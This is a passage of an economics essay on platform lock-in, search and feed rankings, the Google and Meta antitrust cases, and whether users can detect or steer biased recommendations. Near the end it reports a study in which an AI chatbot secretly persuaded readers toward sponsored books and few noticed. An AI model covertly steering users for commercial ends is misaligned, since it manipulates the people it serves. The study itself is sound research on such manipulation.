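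The companies' descriptions of their rivalry give the second reading some support. Meta's executives testified that nearly everyone in the United States already has these apps and is unlikely to abandon any of them, so the companies compete for "marginal time". In the model, competition to get people to join protects users, and that competition is probably weak when so few people are thinking of leaving. Meta also spent around $4 billion on Reels in 2024, which resembles the version of the model in which rivals spend heavily to take time from each other. Unlike the spending in that version, though, Meta's may have bought videos that people value.

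The size of the effects also suggests why feeds compete more through content than by showing fewer advertisements. When Facebook showed some users no advertisements, they spent only 7% more time there. A company that wants more of people's time can gain far more from a format like Reels than from removing advertisements.

On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the first reading, in which Reels made Instagram better for many people, but by much less than the extra time they spend on it suggests. The evidence doesn't show that users would be worse off without the rivalry. The court's finding doesn't show that rivalry made them better off either, because an app can improve over ten years and still be worse than it would have been under different competition. Boasberg acknowledged this possibility but said the comparison is hard to prove directly.

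Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. Meta could ask people who had been off Instagram for a month whether they wanted to return to a version with Reels or one without. Someone choosing in advance is closer to the far-sighted self in the model than someone already scrolling. If most people chose the one without Reels and then spent less time on it, that would be strong evidence for the second reading.

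Meta's test would be more informative if it withheld Reels from whole groups of friends. The people without Reels still used an app on which most others had it, so their friends may have been posting less and spending their time elsewhere. Someone who finds a feed without Reels dull might enjoy it if nobody at their school had Reels.

Bans on rival platforms offer another way to test the two readings. If business stealing drives addictive design, the remaining platforms should make their design less addictive when people have little time to spare, for example by sending fewer notifications. If rivalry mainly improves quality, their recommendations should get worse and users should become less satisfied. Researchers could use India's ban to find out which happened if they had records of the remaining apps' design and users' satisfaction from before and after it, but the figures in the court's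 opinion cover only time spent.

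## What happens when users cannot easily leave?

A platform can treat people worse if they would lose something by leaving. In the search diversion example with one platform, an alternative worth 0.02 cut diversion from 0.8 to 0.5. A switching cost allows more diversion. If everyone loses 0.01 by leaving, the most distant person will accept a visit worth 0.09 instead of 0.10, and the platform can show every visitor the advertisement first.

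Switching costs also weaken competition. Take the example with two platforms and *t* at 0.10, and suppose that only a share *n* of users compare the two. The others stay where they are as long as that is better than nothing. A better list now wins over only *n* times as many people, so the earlier formula for *s* still works if *nk* replaces *k*. (Hagiu and Jullien's model has no switching costs, so this extension is only an illustration.)

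| Users who compare | Diversion *s* | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29 | 0.115 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.104 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.090 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.072 |
| 67% or fewer | 1.00 | 0.065 |

Once a third of users have stopped comparing, both platforms show everyone the advertisement first on every visit. Users who still compare lose too, because each platform shows all its users the same list.

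Users might stay on a platform because a smaller rival lacks data, because their friends are on the platform, because it was the default on their phone, or out of habit.

### How a large user base makes up for a worse algorithm

Recommendation algorithms learn from users' reactions, so a platform with many users can give better recommendations than a rival with better software. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that each commit to a learning algorithm. Each user then picks one platform and stays there. With every recommendation, the algorithm can either use what has worked so far or explore by trying something uncertain. Exploring may disappoint one user but improves later recommendations for everyone on that platform, because all users in the model have the same tastes.

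A two-day example with invented numbers shows how this works. Familiar music is worth 5 a day to every user. A new genre has a 40% chance of being worth 10 a day to everyone and a 60% chance of being worth nothing, and one play is enough to find out. A platform with *n* users plays it to each of them on the first day with probability *e*. Each user then expects

$$R = 10 - e + 2\bigl(1 - (1-e)^n\bigr)$$

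A user who hears the new genre loses 1 on average, because it is worth 4 instead of 5. If anyone has heard it, everyone gains 2 on average on the second day, because there is a 40% chance of gaining 5.

With only one user, the best choice is to play the new genre for certain, which is worth 11. A platform that offered less would lose the user to a rival that offered 11. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that competition for a single user always produces the best available algorithm.

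With 100 users on one platform, the best choice is to play the new genre to about 5% of them. Somebody almost certainly hears it, few users have to test it, and each user expects 11.94. If the platform plays it to only 0.7% of users, there is about an even chance that nobody hears it, and each user expects just over 11. All 100 would then gain by moving together to a rival with the ideal algorithm, but the rival still can't attract anyone. A user who moved alone would leave behind the data from the other 99, and no algorithm can offer a lone user more than 11.

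Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, quality in equilibrium can be anywhere between what a lone user could get and what the best algorithm could achieve with everyone's data. In the example, that range is 11 to 11.94. A platform with the ideal algorithm could therefore make its service worse by up to 0.94 per user, perhaps by adding advertisements, before any user had a reason to leave on their own. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that concern for its reputation might push a platform towards the top of the range, while revenue from promoting certain content might push it towards the bottom.

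The range shrinks to a single point if users care only about today, because other people's data arrives too late to help them. Lock-in through data should therefore be strongest for services that people expect to use for a long time.

### Why sharing the data doesn't fully fix this

One remedy is to let both platforms learn from all users' data. A user who switches alone then still benefits from everyone's data, so a platform with a bad algorithm can no longer rely on its large user base to keep people from leaving.

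However, each user would now prefer a platform that experiments on other people. If both platforms play the new genre to 5% of users, somebody will almost certainly hear it, so a platform can win users by promising not to play it to them on the first day. Exploration falls until it reaches 0.7%, where each user again expects 11 and no longer cares whether they are among those who try the genre. In this example, sharing data gives users no more than they would get alone, and it rules out the better outcomes that were possible when each platform kept its own data.

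The example is extreme because a single play settles the question. Jagadeesan and colleagues study a choice between a safe option and a risky one with noisy results. They prove that in such cases every equilibrium in which both platforms use the same algorithm can fall short of the best outcome, although users never do worse than they would alone.

The model leaves out people who use two platforms at once and groups of friends who move together, both of which would weaken the lock-in. But data advantages can be large. In *United States v. Google LLC* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google received nine times as many searches a day in the United States as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. In a sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

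It is harder to say how much the extra data improves Google's results. Witnesses agreed that each additional piece helps less than the one before, but Mehta found no clear point where more data stops helping. Some of Google's newer ranking systems are trained on about a billion examples, compared with up to a trillion for older ones, so the advantage of having more data may be shrinking. Mehta concluded that the newer systems still hadn't removed the need for user data.

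### Apps that people would pay to get rid of

Someone who quits a social network on their own loses touch with people there, even if all of them would be happier elsewhere. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this among American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

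The researchers asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. They then asked the same question, but supposing that the researchers had also offered other students at the same university money to leave. Finally, they asked whether users would want all participating students, including themselves, to leave together, and how much that would be worth to them. Participants had a reason to answer truthfully because their answers could determine real payments.

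| Situation | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Leave when others have had an offer too | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave the platform. The result is weaker for Instagram, whose median user valued keeping it on campus at about $10.

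Bursztyn and colleagues measure the harm of being left out as the difference between how users value leaving alone and leaving together. It comes to $79 for the average TikTok user and $53 for the average Instagram user. This makes the participation constraint much weaker, because TikTok only has to be better than being the one person who isn't on it, even if users would prefer a world without it. The average user was already $24 worse off than if the app had disappeared from campus, and TikTok could have taken away roughly another $55 of value before that user left.

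*Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports why people stayed on an app they wished didn't exist. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. The same experiment with map apps found no such trap, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies probably doesn't explain the results.

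The evidence that a trap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and people who love an app may have been the least willing. The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the second wave put the chance of it happening for Instagram at 45% on average.

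The survey answers also don't match the payments well. When asked whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, which would make Instagram the bigger trap. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

A platform in this position can keep users by making non-users worse off. The policy brief mentions that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. It also suggests that feeds and notifications could favour posts that people would hate to be alone in missing. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether any ranking does this.

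*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at UNSW Business School that similarly suggests a platform doesn't need to addict people if leaving is worse than staying. Being trapped this way could also make addictive design more profitable. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms limit how addictive they are because people might otherwise refuse to join, and fear of being left out makes people less likely to refuse.

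Bursztyn and colleagues point out that splitting social media among more competing companies might not weaken the trap, and each new app could give people something else to miss out on.

### Defaults and habit

A default setting can keep people on a service even when they would lose no contacts or data by switching. In 2021, Google paid more than $26 billion to Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies to be the default search engine on their products. Judge Mehta found in his 2024 opinion that about half of all US searches went through the places these agreements covered, such as the search bar in Apple's Safari browser. Users can change the setting, but many don't know it exists. When Google secretly switched 26 iPhone users to Bing for a study in 2015, 12 of them didn't notice.

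Defaults are much weaker on computers. Microsoft's Edge browser comes with Windows and uses Bing, yet Google handles 80% of searches on Windows. Most of these now go through Chrome, which people have to download, but Google's share was already 80% when Chrome appeared. Mehta thought Google's quality and well-known brand had probably weakened the default. Google estimated in 2016 that if it lost the Safari default, it would win back 70% of the affected searches on Macs but only 30% on iPhones. Bing handles about 80% of searches on Edge. Mehta took this as evidence of the default's power, but the figure probably overstates that power because many people who dislike Bing have already left Edge.

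Habit can keep people using a service even after switching becomes easy. Antonio Rangel, a behavioural economist who testified for the government, said that people make most searches out of habit, because they search often, on a familiar device, and get an answer immediately. Mehta accepted this. A rival gains little from better results if people never think about which search engine they are using.

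Neeva, a search engine that raised substantial funding and built its own index, closed within four years. Its co-founder Sridhar Ramaswamy blamed the difficulty of getting enough people to use it regularly. Neeva couldn't become even an optional provider on the major browsers, so few people would have come across it, though a founder also has a reason to blame distribution rather than the product.

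Habit gives a platform only limited protection. Rangel also testified that people think more about switching if the default gives them poor results. That protection depends on how poor the results have to be before people switch.

### What happened when Google made its search worse

In a 2020 test lasting about three months, Google deliberately degraded large parts of its search ranking system, including Navboost, which learns from what people click, and the component that handles synonyms. Quality fell by one point on Google's internal scale, about twice the drop that removing Wikipedia from the search engine would cause.

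Global search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%. Mehta concluded in his findings of fact that a significant drop in quality "would not result in a significant loss of revenues", but in his legal analysis he described the same study as showing that Google "would not lose search revenue". The second statement overstates the result, because revenue did fall. Google earned $146 billion from advertising in 2021, according to the opinion, so a loss of that size would be about $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year.

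So Google would lose some revenue by making its search worse, and would profit only if the change saved or earned more than that. Running the search engine cost $8.4 billion in 2020, excluding payments to be the default. Even so, the need to keep users from leaving seems to constrain Google very little, since it kept at least 99% of its revenue when users got clearly worse results.

The long-run loss could be larger, because people may take longer than three months to lose confidence in a search engine, as in Microsoft's experiment with Bing. If Google's users also searched more at first, the extra searches would have raised advertising revenue during the test. Google executive Pandu Nayak also testified that the relationship might not stay linear and that much worse results could drive away far more traffic.

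The study also can't show why people stayed with Google. They may have stayed because of defaults or habit, or because a degraded Google still seemed better than Bing. Mehta found that Google had the best search engine in the country and that it was well ahead on mobile devices, though Bing was about as good on desktop computers. A platform with a large lead in quality can get somewhat worse without losing many users, even if nothing else keeps them there.

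The International Center for Law & Economics white paper *A Critical Analysis of the Google Search Antitrust Decision* makes a similar objection to the case as a whole. It argues that Mehta asked only whether the default agreements could reasonably have helped Google keep its monopoly, when he should have required proof that Bing would have gained substantially more users without them. Half of all searches may go through Google's defaults, but many of the users making them would have chosen Google anyway.

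This is a fair criticism of the 50% figure, and the Windows data support it. But Google's forecasts suggest that defaults matter a great deal. In 2020, Google projected that it would lose 60 to 80% of its iPhone and iPad searches if Apple chose another default. If most of those users would have switched back, Google had little reason to pay Apple so much.

Neither the study nor the ruling shows that Google made its results worse to earn more. The opinion describes several improvements that rivals prompted, and even Bing, with about 6% of searches, put some pressure on Google. After a 2017 comparison found that Bing was much faster, Google started a successful project to speed up its own results. Google also began its public test of the chatbot Bard one day before Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing. Mehta called this "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing search quality".

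### A remedy that relies on AI

On September 2, 2025, Mehta ended Google's unlawful agreements but still allowed it to pay for default placement, partly because a ban could hurt partners such as Apple. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, Google must also give approved competitors some of its search index and data on how users interact with results, but not its advertising data.

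Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He explained that "GenAI changed the course of this case", MLex reports. No witness at the first trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. The California Lawyers Association notes that Mehta found the AI field "highly competitive", with new entrants and billions of dollars in capital. But he acknowledged that no AI company had yet gained ground on Google, and complained that the case required him to look into a crystal ball.

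His prediction could be right. A chatbot is different enough from a search engine to make people reconsider where they look things up, which habit normally prevents. But Google could use the same payments to make its own AI service the default. Sharma (2025) says in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay* that the ruling allows this, and quotes Mehta's admission that phone and browser companies will probably keep choosing Google.

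The data order should reduce one source of lock-in. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, every platform explores too little when platforms share all their data with each other. The order makes Google share only some of its data, but rivals can learn from Google's users without sharing anything in return, which might slightly reduce Google's incentive to experiment. For very small rivals, the gain in quality could easily matter more than that reduction, because even a little data helps them a lot.

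The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the order leaves the main problem, the payments, in place. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thinks Mehta's remedy generally fit the offence and that he was right not to break up the company.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default, arguing that it would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

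MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google wants the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it won by competing on merit. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the existing order.

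Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, sees a pattern, because another judge declined in September 2026 to break up Google's advertising technology business after finding that it, too, was an illegal monopoly. (Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.)

### Do platforms get worse once users are captive?

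The writer Cory Doctorow has popularised the term "enshittification" for the way platforms decline. In his account, a platform first treats users well to attract them. Once they can't easily leave, it makes the service worse for them to please advertisers and sellers. When those businesses depend on the platform too, it gives them worse terms and keeps the gains for its owners. Doctorow thinks this happens because rivals, regulators and easy ways to leave no longer restrain companies, not because companies have become greedier.

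The incentive he describes exists, at least in simple models. New users have no contacts or habits to lose, so they are more likely to compare platforms. If the first column of the table at the start of this section is the share of users who are new, diversion rises from 0.40 to 1 as slower growth reduces that share from 90% to 67%, even though the platform's motives stay the same.

The evidence is strongest for harm to businesses. After a trial, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had charged advertisers more for text ads than it could have in a competitive market. The FTC also accuses Amazon of overcharging advertisers but hasn't yet proved this in court.

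There is less evidence that captive users get a worse service. Google's quality test shows that it could make search considerably worse at a modest cost, but not that it did. Mehta found that Google had kept innovating, and the judge in the FTC's case against Meta found that its apps had improved. Either company might have improved more under stronger competition, so these findings don't refute Doctorow, but they don't fit a simple story of decline. The FTC's claim that Amazon knowingly accepted more irrelevant advertisements would be much better evidence for this stage, if proved at trial.

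The fixed sequence of stages is mostly narrative. To test it, researchers would need to measure a platform's quality in the same way for many years and know when its users became captive. Platforms also sometimes reverse course, as Amazon did when it moved its own brands down in 2023. Amazon was facing two regulators at the time, so the case arguably supports Doctorow's view of regulators. Feeds can also get worse for reasons other than captivity. A platform can misread engagement, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, or copy an absorbing format because its users are free to spend their time elsewhere.

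Work by Bursztyn and colleagues suggests another explanation for why people come to dislike an app. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value of using an app is spread evenly across people from $4 to −$6 a month, and that being left out costs each non-user $4 a month multiplied by the share of people who have joined. At first, only the 40% who enjoy the app join. Staying out now costs $1.60, so another 16% join to avoid that, and this continues until two-thirds of people are users. By then, 40% of the users wish the app didn't exist, even though nobody has changed the algorithm. A researcher who found growing resentment in a survey of users couldn't tell whether it came from this process or from the platform becoming worse.

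## Can users notice biased rankings and punish them?

In Hagiu and Jullien's search diversion model, a platform that could change its ranking after people arrived would show everyone the advertisement first. In the example with one platform, everybody visits when *s* is 0.8, and profit is 1.40. If the platform then raised *s* to 1, some people would give up, but profit would rise to 1.50. Once people expected this, fewer would visit and profit would fall to 1.35. The platform therefore does best if people trust it to keep *s* at 0.8, which gives it a reason to build a reputation for restraint.

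### When honesty pays

Economists developed the theory of such reputations for goods whose quality buyers can't judge before they pay. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a firm may cheat even if every customer hears about it at once, because a firm that barely covers its costs loses nothing when customers leave. A firm stays honest only if being trusted earns it a steady profit worth more than the gain from cheating. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, allowed for the chance that customers don't notice the cheating.

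Applied to rankings, their reasoning gives one condition. Honesty pays if

$$\text{gain from bias per period} \le q \times m \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Here *q* is the chance that users detect the bias in a given period, *m* is the profit the platform loses in each later period if they do, and δ is how much the platform values next period's profit relative to this period's. The present value of those losses at the time of detection is *m*δ/(1 − δ).

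Suppose δ is 0.9, *q* is 5% and *m* is 10. The limit is then 0.05 × 10 × 9, or 4.5. The platform will adopt any bias that earns it more than 4.5 per period and reject any that earns less.

The profit at stake, *m*, can be much smaller than the platform's total profit, as Google's 2020 test of worse search results suggests.

Delay also weakens reputation. If users in the example were certain to find out, the limit would be 90 if it took them one period and about 14 if it took five.

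False alarms make the problem worse, because a platform gains less from honesty if users may punish it anyway. If users also wrongly suspect an honest platform 3% of the time, the limit of 4.5 falls to about 1.4. Users often make such mistakes about advertising in social media posts. *Public want influencer ads to be clearly labelled, new research shows*, from the ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, reports that people mistook some genuine reviews for advertisements and some paid posts for ordinary ones.

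### What a rival does to reputation

A rival may reduce the profit that a good reputation protects, but it also gives users another list to compare. In the example, these effects could combine as follows:

| Situation | Chance of detection *q* | Profit at stake *m* | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 5% | 10 | 4.5 |
| Rival halves *m* | 5% | 5 | 2.25 |
| Rival halves *m* and triples *q* | 15% | 5 | 6.75 |

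If competition halves *m*, it strengthens reputation only if it more than doubles *q*.

Theoretical results differ on whether competition encourages firms to maintain quality. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, finds that competition for customers can eliminate the extra profit that makes a good reputation worth keeping. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, finds that competition lets disappointed customers switch to another firm, and that the threat of losing them makes good firms work hard. Customers in Hörner's model see only a noisy signal of a firm's effort, so they also drive some good firms out of the market.

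Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, attributes Kranton's result partly to the assumption that a firm that cheats earns nothing afterwards, however few rivals it has. Under that assumption, competition can't make the punishment worse. In Bar-Isaac's own model, a firm that cheats can keep selling as a known low-quality producer, and competition reduces what it earns by doing so.

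Bar-Isaac's formulas imply that a few rivals can make honesty easier to sustain, but many can make it harder. In an invented example, high quality is 1, low quality is 0.8, high quality costs an extra 0.1 per unit, and the firms' products are otherwise interchangeable. The firm then stays honest if δ is at least 0.53 with no rivals, 0.47 with two, or 0.64 with ten.

The search diversion example gives a more worrying result. With *t* at 0.10, two platforms that keep their promises each set *s* to 0.29 and earn 0.50. If one breaks its promise and everyone then expects it to show the advertisement first on every visit, its rival can attract users with less effort and does best by raising its own *s* to about 0.57. The platform that lost its reputation keeps 37.5% of users and earns 0.56, more than the 0.50 it earned when people trusted it.

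In this case *m* is negative, so even certain detection wouldn't keep the platform honest. A monopolist with the same numbers would lose 0.05 per period, and would keep its promise if *q* were at least 22%. (Hagiu and Jullien don't analyse this case, and a third platform that kept its promises might restore the punishment.)

### Why a biased list is hard to spot

Users never see the list an unbiased platform would have shown them. They can ask a friend to run the same search, but personalised lists also differ for reasons other than bias. Klein and Leffler thought large firms might be easier to police because a customer's friends and family have probably bought from the same firm, but personalisation removes much of that advantage.

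Bias is probably easiest to notice where everybody wants roughly the same thing. Fletcher and colleagues contrast AAA batteries, where people mostly agree on what is better, with shirts and films, where tastes differ. Someone who is recommended an overpriced battery has reason to be suspicious, but a dull film could just be a bad guess about their taste.

Bias is also hard to notice because even an honest list sometimes disappoints users by chance. Suppose an honest list disappoints a user on 20% of visits and a biased one on 25%. Even a user who knew the honest rate would need about 420 visits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At one visit a week, that would take eight years. If 420 users pooled their experience, they could do it in a week, but few users record how often a list disappoints them.

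Experts with more data also struggle to detect bias. In *Implementing effective remedies for anti-competitive intermediation bias on vertically integrated platforms*, Feasey and Krämer (2019) report that Google's unpaid results were believed to depend on around 200 factors, which the company adjusted about 1,000 times a year. Each change might be an improvement, and bias could build up through many small changes that each look harmless.

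### What people notice

People object to commercial influence when asked about it. In the workshops described in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), participants treated its absence as a basic requirement of search results. But many people don't recognise commercial influence even when it is labelled.

For its *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, showed people a Google search for walking boots and asked why the top four links, all marked "sponsored", were there. Only 51% of search engine users correctly said the links were there solely because someone had paid, compared with 48% in 2018. Among 16 to 24-year-olds, 37% answered correctly. About four in ten users were confident that they could recognise advertising but answered incorrectly.

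The test may be slightly too strict. A quarter of people said the links were the most relevant results, which isn't entirely wrong, because search engines usually consider relevance when they rank advertisements. That answer still suggests that many people treat a paid position as a recommendation.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also tested unlabelled promotion. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or an AI chatbot. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so a participant who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

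Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. Their detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
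| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

The 2.9% figure for the search page is weaker evidence that people can miss bias that affects them, because there was little to detect. The higher ranking barely changed what people chose, and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. Users might notice more if a platform promoted bad books, especially after several disappointments. The chatbot results are stronger evidence. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page, yet only 22% of all participants in the persuasion group noticed any bias.

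### Labels don't work as warnings

The warning and "sponsored" labels roughly doubled the detection score, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues also offered participants $1 in exchange for their book, then repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored. In the three groups that faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. Among people who used the search page, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Reputation depends on whether people would use the same shop again, and this choice measures only what they thought of the book.

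Labeling ads can even help advertisers. Sahni and Nair, in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, ran an experiment on the restaurant search app Zomato. It covered 622 advertising restaurants and 265,975 people over about six weeks, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016). Some people saw a restaurant's listing labeled as an advertisement, and others saw the same listing without the label. The restaurant was more appealing to people when its listing was labeled.

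This fits Klein and Leffler's suggestion that customers can take heavy advertising spending as a sign that a firm plans to keep them happy, since it would otherwise waste the money. Sahni and Nair conclude that clear labels benefit users, advertisers and the platform. That is a good reason to require labels, but it also means that they put little pressure on a platform to show fewer advertisements. Users also can't learn from a label which better results the advertisement pushed down the page.

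### What audits and disclosure rules can find

Outside researchers can pool far more observations than any one user, but they often depend on the platform for data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data from the largest platforms. In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) tested whether YouTube's search tool for outside software is good enough for such research by running eleven searches every week for six months.

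The number of videos Rieder and colleagues could find from a given period fell sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, although the videos were still on YouTube. Identical searches also returned different videos at different times. An auditor using this tool could easily mistake missing data for a change in the ranking. Rieder and colleagues didn't show that YouTube's own search page is biased, but the tool's unreliability makes it harder for outsiders to check. Browser extensions, which the 2026 study of X's feed used, avoid the problem by recording what users see.

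Even when rules require a platform to explain its rankings, it can disclose its main ranking factors without revealing which objectives led it to choose them. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, list fifteen objectives other than giving independent advice that could shape a platform's recommendations. They find that the EU's Digital Markets Act protects some user choices through its rules on ranking, data and transparency, but doesn't regulate the power to steer users as such.

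Feasey and Krämer, whose project Facebook helped support, doubt that disclosing ranking factors is enough, because few people could understand them and nobody could infer the company's intentions without its internal documents. Disclosure could also help sellers manipulate the ranking. X's published code, which leaves out the trained model, has similar limits.

They recommend giving regulators the results of a platform's own experiments and the power to order new ones. This seems more promising, since Google's test of worse search results, which became public through a court case, is better evidence of what restrains the company than a list of ranking factors would be. Regulators would still have to consider how sellers and others adjust to the way a platform recommends things. Franck and Peitz (2026) point out in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* that a comparison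 that holds their behaviour fixed can miss part of the harm.

### Who has made platforms change

Regulators were involved in the clearest cases where exposing bias led to a different ranking. After the European Commission found that Google had favoured its own shopping service, Google let rival services bid for places in the shopping box at the top of its results. Google's service bids too, but its payments stay within the company, which could let it outbid rivals. Feasey and Krämer report that Google appears to have dealt with this by capping its service's bids at 80% of what retailers pay the service. The remedy gave rivals access to the box, but it also gave Google a new source of income from them.

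Amazon's abrupt demotion of its own brands in 2023 is another likely case, since it came within weeks of action by regulators in the US and Europe.

It is much harder to find a documented case of users leaving a platform in large numbers because someone exposed a biased ranking. Meta's satisfaction surveys followed general news about the company, which suggests that users react to bad publicity, but not necessarily to publicity about rankings. Concern for this kind of reputation gives a company little reason to improve its feed rather than just manage its image.

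Regulators can deter bias even if users never notice it, because a fine doesn't depend on anyone leaving. In the numerical example, a 10% chance per period of a fine of 50 would raise the limit from 4.5 to 9.5. But regulators have the same trouble as users in telling bias from a bad guess, and a fine deters less if it comes years later.

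## Can users steer the ranking or choose another one?

Users who stay on a platform can still try to change what it shows them. The simplest way is to train the algorithm by choosing what to click on and what to skip. Some platforms also provide settings, and a few networks allow users to let someone else do the ranking.

### Skipping what you would enjoy

People sometimes skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want more like it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth doing. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has a deliberating self and an impulsive self. The deliberating self decides whether to start a recommended item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm tries to maximise the time the user spends and learns from which items the user starts.

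One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to this user and keeps them listening for 20 minutes, while each recommendation of the singer is worth 8 and keeps them listening for 40. If the user always accepts the singer's songs, the platform gets twice as much listening time from recommending them and has no reason to offer anything else. If the user accepts them less than half the time, each recommendation of the singer brings in under 20 minutes on average, so the platform benefits from switching to calm music.

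The cost to the user depends on other people. If enough listeners want calm music, the algorithm offers it from the start and nobody has to refuse anything. If most want the singer, this user has to refuse the singer outright to stand out. That costs 8 once and gains 2 on every later recommendation, so it pays only for someone who looks at least five recommendations ahead, counting the refused one. In general, the user's horizon must exceed

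$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_b$ is the value of what the user really wants and $r_a$ is the value of the tempting item. (The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the user values the next recommendation relative to this one.) Users with a shorter horizon keep accepting the singer, so the algorithm ends up steering them.

A button for showing disinterest reduces the burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. The user can then accept the singer about half the time and let the click reveal what they want. If a click costs *c*, and calm music holds the user for a fraction ρ of the time the singer does, the required horizon falls to

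$$\frac{r_b - (\rho r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}$$

With ρ at 0.5 and a click that costs 1, the results are:

| Value of the tempting item | Loss per recommendation without steering | Horizon needed | Horizon needed with a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 12.5 |

Steering is hardest when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when the user loses least by giving up. But in this model, a user's preferences stay the same for only one session, since the same person may want something different on the way home. Someone who opens an app for three recommendations has little time to make up for what they lose by refusing one.

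Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly infers their strategies. Real users are probably worse at steering than these assumptions imply, particularly on feeds that play the next video automatically and give them few chances to deliberate and refuse.

### Liking things for other people's sake

Recommendation algorithms often predict one person's tastes from those of similar people, so a user's clicks also affect what strangers see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of such platforms and found that 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Some users organise campaigns to do this. Readers on TikTok, for example, have encouraged each other to engage with marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

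In Fedorova and colleagues' model, the algorithm learns only the strongest patterns in users' ratings, because learning every taste would take too much data. Suppose 100 readers rate a popular novel 5, and four others like only a niche novel, which they also rate 5. The strength of each pattern (a singular value of the table of ratings) is the rating times the square root of the number of readers, so it is 50 for the popular novel and 10 for the niche one. If the algorithm ignores patterns with a strength of 20 or less, it recommends the popular novel to the four readers, who don't like it.

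Now suppose some of the 100 rate the niche novel 4, although it doesn't interest them:

| Participants | Strength of the weaker pattern | Do the four readers get the niche novel? | Total of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | No | 520 |
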